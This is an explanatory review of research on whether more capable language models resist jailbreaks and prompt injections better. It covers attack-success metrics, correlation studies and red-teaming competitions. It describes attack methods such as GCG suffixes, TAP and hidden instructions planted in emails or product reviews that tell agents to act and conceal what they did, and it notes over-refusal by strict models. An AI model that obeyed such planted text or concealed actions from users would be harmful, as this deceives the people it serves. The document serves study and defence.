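# Jailbreak resistance and general capability in language models

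## Jailbreaks, attack success rates and capability scores

Jailbreak resistance is the degree to which a language model keeps refusing what its developer wants it to refuse when a user tries to get round the refusal. General capability is how well the model reasons, writes code, answers exam questions and does other ordinary work. Capability has improved very quickly, and some measures of safe behaviour have risen with it, but jailbreak resistance mostly has not improved automatically as models became more capable. The models with the best exam results are not reliably the hardest to break, and the differences between developers seem to depend more on safety training and the protections around a model than on its general ability. Some studies do find a strong relation between capability and resistance, but whether they really conflict with the others depends a good deal on what each one measured.

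### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. During this stage, called pretraining, its developer adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it is good at predicting the next fragment of a word across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. The model learns a lot of information this way, but it doesn't yet behave consistently. When given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

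Further training on example conversations and on ratings of the model's replies turns the predictor into an assistant. This stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. Safety training that includes attacks people or programs have already found against the model is usually called adversarial training. None of this reliably removes the underlying knowledge. The model learns to refuse requests of a certain kind, so it may still answer a request that doesn't look like that kind or that strongly encourages a different response.

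Developers also put protections outside the model, most often a safeguard classifier, which is a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks the harmful ones. "Safeguard" covers both trained-in and external protections. The distinction matters when comparing jailbreak resistance with capability, because two products can share one model and differ only in their external protections. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes such a pair. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Because the two share a model, a score for that model can't predict a difference in protection between them.

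### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to give help it was trained or instructed to refuse. For example, suppose a school sets up a model as a maths tutor and instructs it to give hints but never final answers. If a pupil claims to be the teacher checking the answer key and the tutor gives the answers, the pupil has jailbroken it, though harmlessly. The pupil did this by misrepresenting the situation, without changing the software.

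Some jailbreaks work once, on one request. Developers worry more about universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that work on many different harmful requests. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that this is because a harmful project usually takes many exchanges with a model, so a single toxic reply is of little use.

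In a prompt injection, the attacker is normally someone other than the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes a third party planting malicious instructions in material that enters the conversation. The system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026 gives the example of an email with hidden text asking for a month of internal messages to be forwarded. When the user asks an assistant to summarise the inbox, the assistant reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages.

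Usage of the term "prompt injection" varies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes a large public attack competition, also applies it to attacks typed straight into the chat, and distinguishes "direct" from "indirect" injections. Many of the direct ones are jailbreaks. Jailbreaks and prompt injection have the same cause, which is that the model gives weight to text it should distrust, but a developer can do well on one and badly on the other.

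### Attack success rates

Robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour under attack. Researchers usually report it as an attack success rate (ASR), where a lower rate means a more robust model. Every test has a target (the model under attack), an attacker (the person or model writing the attacks) and a judge (the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded). The attacker may work on the target directly, or develop an attack against another model and then try it on the target, which is called a transfer attack. Judges often disagree about whether the same reply counts as a success.

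The rate itself comes in several versions:

- **Per attempt:** the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts.
- **Per behaviour:** the share of harmful behaviours, or requests, for which at least one attempt succeeded.
- **Within k attempts:** the share of behaviours for which at least one of a fixed number k of attempts succeeded. The usual notation is ASR@k, so ASR@1 allows one attempt at each behaviour.

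The same set of attacks can have very different success rates depending on whether they are counted per attempt, per user session or per behaviour. Participants in the competition just mentioned made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and a little over 62,000 succeeded, which is roughly 3.4% per attempt. The average rate per user session was 12.7%. The rate per behaviour was 100%, because participants elicited every target behaviour from every model at least once.

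Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how easily comparisons of attack success rates can mislead. They re-examined a published result in which one attack scored 89% and another 31% against the same version of Meta's Llama 2. The higher-scoring attack sampled 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the other sampled only one. Much of the gap could come from the number of replies sampled.

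### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each of k independent attempts at a request succeeds with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Over a hundred attempts, that chance is about 63% when p is 1% and about 99% when p is 5%.

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
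| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |

If a developer cuts the attack success rate per attempt from 5% to 1%, an attacker with 100 tries still succeeds more often than not, and one with 500 tries succeeds about 99% of the time. Two models with these rates can therefore look very different or nearly identical, depending on k, the number of attempts.

A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request again, even when no jailbreak is used. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 plainly worded harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. An evaluator model rated none of them as successful in the basic test. When the researchers sampled 100 replies to each request at an ordinary randomness setting, the same evaluator rated 50% of the requests as successful, although some of the replies were incoherent or off-topic.

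### Why real attempts are not independent

The simple formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Published figures differ from its predictions, usually by showing fewer broken behaviours. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single attempt at a strong prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. From that rate, the formula predicts success in about 38% of cases within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

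Unequal difficulty explains much of such a gap. Suppose that out of 100 requests, ten succeed half the time and ninety never do. The average success rate per attempt is 5%. After a hundred attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded on ten requests, whereas a 5% rate on every request would give about ninety-nine. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a similar pattern, with a more gradual spread of difficulty, in data on 159 harmful requests put to leading models. For each individual request, success rose with repetition roughly as the formula predicts. The average over all requests rose much more slowly because a minority had tiny success rates and kept failing.

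Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this observation to make predictions. They assume that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α is fitted to the data. With α at 0.4, a value from their simulations, ten times as many attempts still leave about 40% of the remaining requests unbroken. A low α means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so two models with the same ASR@1 but different α can have quite different rates at a thousand attempts. Rankings can even reverse as attempts increase. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered the text did worse than a rival method at one attempt but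 had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

An attacker's chance of success can also change between attempts. It improves if the attacker reads a refusal and changes approach, but an attacker who keeps rewording the same bad idea may fail a hundred times for the same reason. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 system card reports on an automated attacker from Gray Swan that was allowed 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, 2.68% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had that same chance of success, the attacker would have broken practically all 40 scenarios, but it broke 27. The success rate also depends on the attacker. When Gray Swan trained a stronger version, the rate per attempt on the same 40 scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93%.

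This is also why a long run of failed attacks is only limited reassurance. Willison (2026), commenting on a test in which 6,000 injection attempts failed, thinks that training against such attacks appears to make them much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where one success could do irreversible damage. If the attempts were independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate of that kind of attempt below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence, but this limit would not apply to a better attacker.

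Some testers don't use attack success rates. Davies instead measures how long his team takes to find an attack. He calls this a rough metric, but it includes the time an attacker spends learning.

### Capability scores and correlations

The other half of the comparison is a capability score, a single number for general ability. Some researchers use the score from one benchmark. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists, while MMLU-Pro covers a wider range of academic subjects. A single benchmark stops being useful once the leading models all score near the top, because small differences in score are then weak evidence of differences in ability. Other researchers combine many benchmarks. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the rest, so a statistical procedure can extract a common factor, a weighted average that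 captures as much as possible of what the results share. This factor depends less on the quirks of any one benchmark, but it still reflects the choice of benchmarks.

The capability score and the ASR may also describe different models. In the coding test above, Anthropic's classifiers sent most of the requests addressed to Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote 95% of the valid replies. The ASR measured for Fable 5.1, 9.26% per attempt, is therefore almost entirely a measurement of Opus 4.8. Plotting it against Fable 5.1's capability scores would combine results from two different models.

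Three statistics appear repeatedly in this literature. In each case, take capability on one axis and ASR on the other.

Pearson's r measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. It is negative when more capable models tend to be harder to jailbreak.

Spearman's rank correlation does the same calculation on the models' ranks, so it measures only how closely the order by capability matches the order by ASR. It is also negative when more capable models tend to be harder to break.

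R² is the share of the variation in ASR that a fitted line accounts for, and with a single capability score it equals r squared. It ranges from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show whether more capable models are harder or easier to break.

Some researchers plot robustness instead of ASR, which reverses the signs of the two correlations. Davies does this in a chart of competition results against GPQA scores. The line slopes gently upwards and R² is 0.097, so r is about +0.31 with robustness, or −0.31 with ASR. The relation is weak, with GPQA accounting for roughly a tenth of the variation. The estimate is also imprecise if the number of models is small. With twenty models, a standard 95% interval around 0.31 would run from about −0.15 to 0.66.

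### Three claims that need separate evidence

"Capability does not bring robustness" can mean at least three things, and writers often slide from one to another.

**Capability scores do not predict robustness across developers.** The direct test of this claim is to run the same attacks on many developers' models and compare the results with the models' capability scores. Safeguards differ greatly between developers, so a weak correlation may only mean that those differences outweigh other factors. The competition data support a mild form of the claim. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the correlation between capability and robustness as limited, but notes that more capable models tend to be less vulnerable.

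**Larger models in one family are not reliably more robust.** A model family is a set of models from one developer and generation, trained in similar ways at different sizes. Comparing models within a family holds much of the safety training roughly constant, unlike comparing models across developers. The two comparisons can give different results. If every developer's larger models were harder to break, but the developers with the most capable models had the weakest safeguards, a chart of all the models together could show no relation between capability and robustness.

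**Capability has no causal effect on robustness.** This is the strongest claim and the hardest to test. Testing it would require models that differ in capability but have the same safety training and safeguards. Even if those models proved equally robust, two opposing effects could be cancelling out, because a more capable model may be better at recognising a disguised harmful request and also better at following the elaborate instructions that disguise it. Davies makes a weaker claim. He says that the gains in robustness so far have come mainly from effort and investment, and that his team has not yet seen evidence that smarter models are the primary driver.

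## Correlating jailbreak resistance with general capability across models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large attempt to correlate jailbreak resistance with capability in *Safetywashing*, a wider study of safety benchmarks. They suspected that many of these benchmarks mostly measure general ability. If so, a developer could train a larger model and present its higher safety scores as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". To find out which benchmarks allow this, they ran a wide range of them on the same models and correlated each one with a capability score. TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2%, about as high as an ordinary capability test, but the results for jailbreak tests were very different.

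### The method, step by step

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering common-sense reasoning, language, science, medicine and mathematics. They arranged the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They standardised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't outweigh the others.

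The next step was principal component analysis, a standard way to extract a common factor from many benchmarks. This factor, the first principal component (PC₁), consists of one weight per benchmark. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its standardised results, or (B · PC₁)ᵢ for model i. In the chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. The score only compares models within the set. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B had the highest, 4.85, and the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models had the lowest, −7.56.

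A single score still summarizes newer models reasonably well. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component captured 79.4% of the variation in a recent set of frontier models.

Finally, Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between each benchmark and the capability score. They write the results as percentages, so "−31.4%" is a rank correlation of −0.314. They also correlated each benchmark with the computing power used in training, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

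### A worked example

Suppose there are five models, two capability tests and two safety tests. All the numbers here are invented.

| Model | Science test | Maths test | Capability score | Accuracy on altered text | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | −2.0 | 40% | 80% |
| B | 40 | 30 | −1.0 | 45% | 60% |
| C | 50 | 60 | 1.0 | 55% | 50% |
| D | 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 60% | 90% |
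| E | 70 | 50 | 1.5 | 70% | 70% |

The science scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, so model A's 30 becomes −1.41. The maths scores have a mean of 40 and the same standard deviation, so A's 20 also becomes −1.41. With just two standardised tests that correlate positively, PC₁ always gives them equal weights of 1/√2. Model A's capability score is therefore (−1.41 − 1.41)/√2 = −2. PC₁ captures 85% of the variation in this example.

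From least to most capable, the models are A, B, D, C and E. When no two models tie, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Ranking the models by accuracy on altered text gives the same order as capability except that C and D are swapped, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. From least to most resistant to jailbreaks, the models are C, B, E, A and D, so Σd² is 26 and the correlation with capability is −0.3.

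The same jailbreak results would give a correlation of +0.3 if the last column recorded the percentage of attacks that succeeded (20% for A, 40% for B and so on).

### Altered text, jailbreaks and images

Ren and colleagues used two generations of adversarial tests for language models. The older ones try to make a model answer a question wrongly:

- **ANLI** asks whether one statement follows from another. People wrote the examples specifically to fool the leading language models of the time.
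- **AdvGLUE** takes ordinary language-understanding questions and adds typos, replaced words, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences.
- **AdvGLUE++** uses stronger word changes, which its makers optimised against early chat models.

The newer tests try to make a model help with something it should refuse. All three draw on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests:

- **Human-written jailbreaks** are 1,405 templates that users had written and circulated.
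- **TAP** (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) has an attacker model write persuasive prompts, branch out from the promising ones and drop the rest.
- **GCG** (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of text that makes compliance more likely when an attacker adds it to a request. The string often looks like nonsense.

For comparison, they tested image classifiers, using ordinary classification accuracy as the capability score. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that classifiers often mislabel. PGD (Projected Gradient Descent) makes small calculated changes to an image's pixels so that the classifier mislabels it.

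| Test | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| AdvGLUE | 65.5% | 69.2% |
| AdvGLUE++ | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| TAP | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| GCG | −28.4% | −9.2% |
| ImageNet-A (images) | 97.9% | – |
| PGD (images) | −41.8% | – |

The older text tests largely measured capability, because a model that understands language better copes better with typos and clumsy paraphrases. The unaltered AdvGLUE questions had a capability correlation of 61.7%, so the alterations barely changed what the questions measured.

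A jailbroken model usually understands the request well enough to answer it, and fails by answering. Being better at answering doesn't prevent this. The correlation between rule-following and capability also weakens as the tests become more adversarial. It was 57.8% on simple instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. On a set of scenarios with explicit rules, it was 41.6% for straightforward cases and 16.1% when a user tried to talk the model out of the rule.

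The parallel with images is weaker than the table suggests. For PGD, Ren and colleagues used only adversarially trained classifiers, many of which were the same network trained at different strengths. Stronger adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, so one would expect a negative correlation in such a set. Much of that correlation probably reflects how hard the developers trained for robustness rather than any effect of accuracy itself.

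### The sign of the jailbreak correlations

The minus signs in the table are easy to misread, and at least one prominent paper has misread them. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) cite Ren and colleagues as finding a negative correlation between jailbreaking *success* and capability, which would mean that more capable models are harder to jailbreak. They later describe their own results, in which attack success falls as the target becomes more capable, as consistent with that correlation.

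The original paper supports the opposite reading, that the more capable models in this set resisted jailbreaks slightly worse. According to a footnote in its methods section, the paper converts the share of successful attacks into the share of failed attacks, so that higher means safer. The caption of the detailed results in the appendix also lists attack failure rate as the metric for the HarmBench tests. The correlation of −31.4% between capability and attack failure is therefore a correlation of +31.4% between capability and attack success.

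The appendix also has results for 27 base models, which have had only pretraining. Their correlations are far more negative, at −79.2% for human-written jailbreaks, −78.7% for TAP and −61.5% for GCG. These figures make more sense if they describe attack failure, because a stronger base model is better at writing what the prompt asks for. If they described attack success, models that nobody had trained to refuse would become much harder to jailbreak as they became more capable, which is hard to believe.

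The mistake means that the two studies disagree about the direction of the relation, so neither replicates the other. But the mistake doesn't undermine the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues, which cover more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

### What a failed attack measures

The base-model results also point to a problem with the chat-model results. An attack can fail because the model refuses, or because it tries to help but produces something useless, and both count as safe in the attack failure rate. Part of a weak model's score therefore reflects incompetence rather than refusal, which makes capable models look worse by comparison.

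Plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, give some idea of how much this could matter. The correlation between capability and failure on these requests was −65.5% in base models and −18.2% in chat models. The base models had no refusal training, so most of their correlation probably comes from competence. Competence may also explain some of the chat models' negative correlation under jailbreaks, because once a jailbreak stops a model from refusing, the usefulness of its answer depends on its ability. But Ren and colleagues did not separate refusals from failed attempts, so the size of this effect is unknown.

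The choice of models probably contributed as well. The two Mixtral models in the set had capability scores of 3.35 and 4.85, among the highest, while Meta's three Llama 2 models scored between −1.86 and 1.21. Panfilov and colleagues describe Mixtral 8x7B as having minimal safety tuning, and found the Llama 2 models unusually hard to jailbreak for their capability. A few cases like these are enough to lower a correlation across 26 models, and they reflect Mistral's and Meta's training choices.

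A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on a large set of models, 134 of which had complete results, using the kind of statistics exam boards use to work out which questions measure the same ability. A single factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, and they needed three factors to reach 77%, so there is no general safety score comparable to the general capability score. HarmBench belonged to a factor they call refusal strictness. Models that did well on HarmBench and a similar benchmark tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless questions that merely look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, so a high refusal score can come from good judgement or from general caution.

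One remedy is to measure each model with and without the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does this, using the same harm types, judges and grading rules in both conditions. The difference, which it calls the Resilience Gap, measures how much an attack weakens a model's ordinary safety. This removes some of the effect of a model's general caution, but a model that answers most harmful requests even without an attack can also have a small gap, because it has little safety to lose.

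### How much the 2024 result supports

Ren and colleagues describe all their jailbreak correlations as low. They treat anything below 40% as low, having found that ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average. The correlation for TAP is −42.8%, which exceeds that threshold if the sign is ignored, so their description is not quite right by their own standard. More capable models did noticeably worse on TAP, so the result doesn't support the view that capability makes models more robust, but "unrelated to capability" is also too strong. The other two correlations are weaker, and with only 26 models, a 95% interval around the figure for human-written jailbreaks would include zero.

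All three jailbreak sets consisted of transfer attacks, with no prompts adapted to the model under test. The results show how well each model resists a fixed set of attacks, and a determined attacker might produce a different ranking. The success of GCG strings, in particular, may depend partly on how similar the target is to the model they were developed on.

The correlations also covered only models with weights that anyone could download, all from 2023 and early 2024, the period of Llama 2, Falcon and the first Llama 3 models. The researchers excluded closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they could not run all the necessary tests on them. The result is therefore weak evidence about models whose developers have since spent heavily on jailbreak resistance, or about products with safeguard classifiers around the model.

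A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that assigned safety scores at random would have a correlation of about zero. A high correlation can show that a test mostly measures general ability, but if the correlation is low, we need other evidence to establish what the test measures.

### Whether intelligence should bring robustness

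Before giving their numbers, Ren and colleagues set out the informal arguments on each side, under a heading that calls them "dubious". They argue that plausible arguments can support either conclusion, so the relationship has to be measured.

One argument for expecting more intelligent models to be more robust is that both qualities depend on generalisation. A model that resists adversarial inputs must have learned better internal representations and must cope with situations unlike its training data, and coping with new situations is much of what people mean by intelligence. For example, making self-driving cars robust is a large part of making them work at all. A related argument is that it would be strange to call a system superintelligent if a tiny change to an image could fool it, so continued scaling should eventually make models robust.

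The case against expecting a correlation is that robustness concerns the worst case, whereas intelligence tests measure the average case. Fixing the bugs that make a program crash on malformed input doesn't make it faster or easier to use, and humans, despite their intelligence, still see optical illusions. Also, as defenders become more capable, so do the people and models looking for weaknesses, so the balance between them may not change.

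The superintelligence argument is most convincing for errors of perception, and the results on altered text fit it well. Applying it to jailbreaks also requires assuming that a model that recognizes a manipulation will refuse. Whether it does depends on what its developer trained it to do. The argument about improving attackers is harder to judge from this study because the attacks were fixed. Even if capable models had resisted these old attacks very well, equally capable attackers might still have been able to break them.

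### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the whole *Safetywashing* analysis on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studies safety tests for AI agents but also includes a jailbreak test. They gave each model 50 forbidden requests using three published jailbreak templates. They measured capability as the average of standardised scores on GPQA and MMLU, an older academic test related to MMLU-Pro. As in *Safetywashing*, higher scores on the jailbreak test mean safer models.

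Across 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the rank correlation between capability and jailbreak safety was +0.08, close to zero. When Wang and colleagues expanded the set to 41 models from 12 developers, it rose to +0.34, with a 95% interval from +0.03 to +0.60. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance. Still, the relationship in the larger set is mildly positive, whereas the 2024 study found a mildly negative one.

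This could mean that capability has begun to help. It could also reflect the age of the attack templates, which date from 2023 and which developers have had years to train against. Newer models tend to be both more capable and better prepared for well-known jailbreaks, so a positive correlation could appear even if capability contributed nothing. One template had already become too weak to be useful by itself, since half of the 22 models tested in the first round refused every request that used it. A fairer test would use attacks that were new to every model.

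Jailbreak safety also varied widely among models of similar capability. Among the more capable models, scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.99, where 1 is safest. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found large differences between developers, though they had only a few models from each and do not claim that the developer caused the difference. When they looked at each developer's models separately, the correlation was positive for some developers and negative for others, with an average of +0.26.

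Jailbreak safety correlated well with one other measure, AgentHarm, which tests whether a model acting as an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. The correlation was +0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for capability. Some agreement is unsurprising because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, but it suggests that the jailbreak scores reflect a fairly consistent tendency that GPQA and MMLU don't capture. AgentHarm scores also mix safety with competence, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe.

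The newer data also show a contrast between recognising harm and resisting it. Wang and colleagues had models read records of agents at work and judge whether the behaviour was unsafe. The models' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of +0.71 with MMLU. More capable models were clearly better at spotting unsafe behaviour by others, but capability only weakly predicted whether they would comply with a harmful request themselves. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents take harmful actions, reports a similarly weak correlation of about +0.10 between safety on that test and a model's rating in LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

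## What two large red-teaming competitions found

Red-teaming competitions avoid the weakness of old jailbreak templates by paying people to attack models directly and change their approach when an attack fails. Gray Swan has hosted two large ones, the Agent Red Teaming challenge in spring 2025 and a later competition on indirect prompt injection, whose results came out in March 2026. In both, more capable models tended to be slightly harder to break, but models of similar capability differed a great deal in how hard they were to break.

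Both competitions tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. The 2025 challenge covered both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The injection competition didn't test jailbreaks, so its results are evidence about jailbreak resistance only to the extent that models that resist injections also tend to resist jailbreaks.

### How the competitions worked

The 2025 challenge ran for a month, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios. Each scenario gave the model a job, some simulated tools and rules to follow. In one, the model was a medical clerk with access to the records of 100 patients, told to look up only the records of the patient it was talking to. The participant had to get it to reveal someone else's record. In another, the model sold insulin at a regulated price, and the participant had to make it overcharge.

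Participants could use both direct and indirect attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports average success rates per user session of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones.

In the injection competition, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every attack was indirect, meaning that the participant wrote text that the agent would come across while doing an innocent job for a user. Participants had one chance per conversation. Some agents called tools, some wrote code and some operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker hides an instruction among the existing reviews for the assistant to post a one-star review instead and report that all went well.

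The two competitions judged success differently. In the 2025 competition, an automated judge gave a quick verdict and experts at the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals. In the injection competition, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. A program checked the action, for example by comparing the agent's tool call with the one the attacker wanted. A language model then judged whether the agent's final reply hid or explained away what had happened.

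Participants in both competitions saw only the models' code names, so their opinions of developers could not easily influence which models they attacked. In 2025 most of the code names were names of stars, such as Aldebaran for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Vega for GPT-4.5. Gray Swan later identified 15 of the 22 models but kept the other seven anonymous at their developers' request.

Even with model names hidden, a model that attracted better or more persistent attackers would look weaker than it was. The organisers of the injection competition checked for this and found that most models had a similar number of attackers, roughly 130 to 160, and that this number had no clear relation to the success rate. The models' ranking by successes also stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. Still, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results mostly reflect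 the methods of a fairly small group.

Participants spread their effort less evenly across models in 2025. They started 118,905 chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 57,382 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, probably because Claude was harder to break and took more tries. The five leading participants tied with 924 different successes each, out of 968 possible combinations of model and scenario. A skilled attacker could therefore break almost any model in almost any scenario, and the success rates mainly show how many tries it took.

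The injection competition also left out safeguard classifiers. The organisers asked developers who normally run them to switch them off, so the results compare models rather than finished products.

### How the models ranked

Gray Swan (2025) published the number of chats and successes for every model in the first competition. These are the 15 that it named:

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Chats per success |
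|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | Anthropic | 1.47% | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.61% | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.85% | 54 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 2.41% | 41 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 2.44% | 41 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 2.50% | 40 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 2.56% | 39 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 2.58% | 39 |
| Command R | Cohere | 3.72% | 27 |
| Grok 2 | xAI | 4.15% | 24 |
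| o3-mini | OpenAI | 4.23% | 24 |
| o3-mini, high effort | OpenAI | 4.75% | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 5.89% | 17 |
| Pixtral Large | Mistral | 6.23% | 16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 6.49% | 15 |

Anthropic's models took four of the first five places, and Meta's and Mistral's took the last three. Some results are hard to explain by capability. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small, cheap model, did as well as o1, which was far better at reasoning. Command R was one of the weakest models on ordinary benchmarks but was harder to break than o3-mini, which was very good at science and maths. The figure for o3 is less certain than the rest because the model was added late and had only 13,958 chats.

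Anthropic's models also did best in the injection competition. The attack success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 models did well, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, at 8.5%. Participants found at least one working attack in all 37 scored scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only 13 for Opus 4.5.

The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 is smaller if one ignores concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its reply also met the concealment criteria. Opus 4.5 met the concealment criteria in 23.7% of the cases where it carried out the harmful action, which implies that it did so in about 2% of attempts. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro thus succeeded about 17 times as often as attacks on Opus 4.5 by the official measure, which also requires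 concealment, and about eight times as often counting harmful actions alone.

Anthropic proposed the injection competition and commented on its design, and its models had the best results. The code names and the automatic check on actions limit how much Anthropic's involvement could have affected the ranking. The choice of scenarios could still suit some developers' training better than others. The organisers suspect a similar effect in the coding scenarios, where attacks succeeded least often of the three settings, perhaps because these scenarios used real transcripts that resemble the models' safety training.

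### The correlation with GPQA

For the 2025 challenge, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* compares GPQA scores with how often saved attacks worked on each model, rather than with the success rates in the table above. Gray Swan and its partners saved about 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt broke most models in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attempts raised that to close to 100% for most models.

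The paper reports a "non-negligible negative correlation" between capability and attack success, but concludes that there is "minimal to no consistent correlation", citing two pairs of OpenAI models. According to the paper, o3-mini and o4-mini have similar capabilities but differ substantially in robustness. GPT-4.5 is roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and does better on capability benchmarks, but it was no more robust. In the competition, the attack success rate was 2.58% for GPT-4.5 and 2.41% for GPT-4o.

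These pairs show that a capability score can be a poor guide to a particular model's robustness, even among models from the same developer. They are still compatible with the correlation, because a weak tendency across 19 models allows for many exceptions. "Weak" would have been a better description than "minimal to no". The paper similarly finds that newer models are only slightly more robust than older ones, if at all.

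The R² of 0.097 that Davies showed in December 2025 appears to come from the same challenge. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes the chart, describes the data as saved attacks from its "Agent Security" competition, and cites the institute's joint paper with Gray Swan for the method. The institute draws the same conclusion as Davies about developers' effort, but the chart doesn't measure effort. The institute's experience of testing individual systems is more direct evidence for that conclusion.

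In the injection competition, the correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, was −0.31. If capability and attack success were unrelated, about three in ten samples of this size would show a correlation at least this strong (p = 0.3). Thirteen models are too few to distinguish a weak relation from no relation.

Squaring −0.31 gives 0.096, almost exactly the R² from the 2025 challenge. The match is probably a coincidence, because the institute published its chart about three months before the injection competition's results came out, and the two competitions tested largely different models. If so, two separate sets of data suggest a weak relation in the same direction. But they aren't fully independent, since the same company hosted both competitions and several developers had models in both.

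### Models with the same capability score

The organisers of the injection competition thought that a model's family and training affected its resistance to attacks more than its capability did. Their main example was a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

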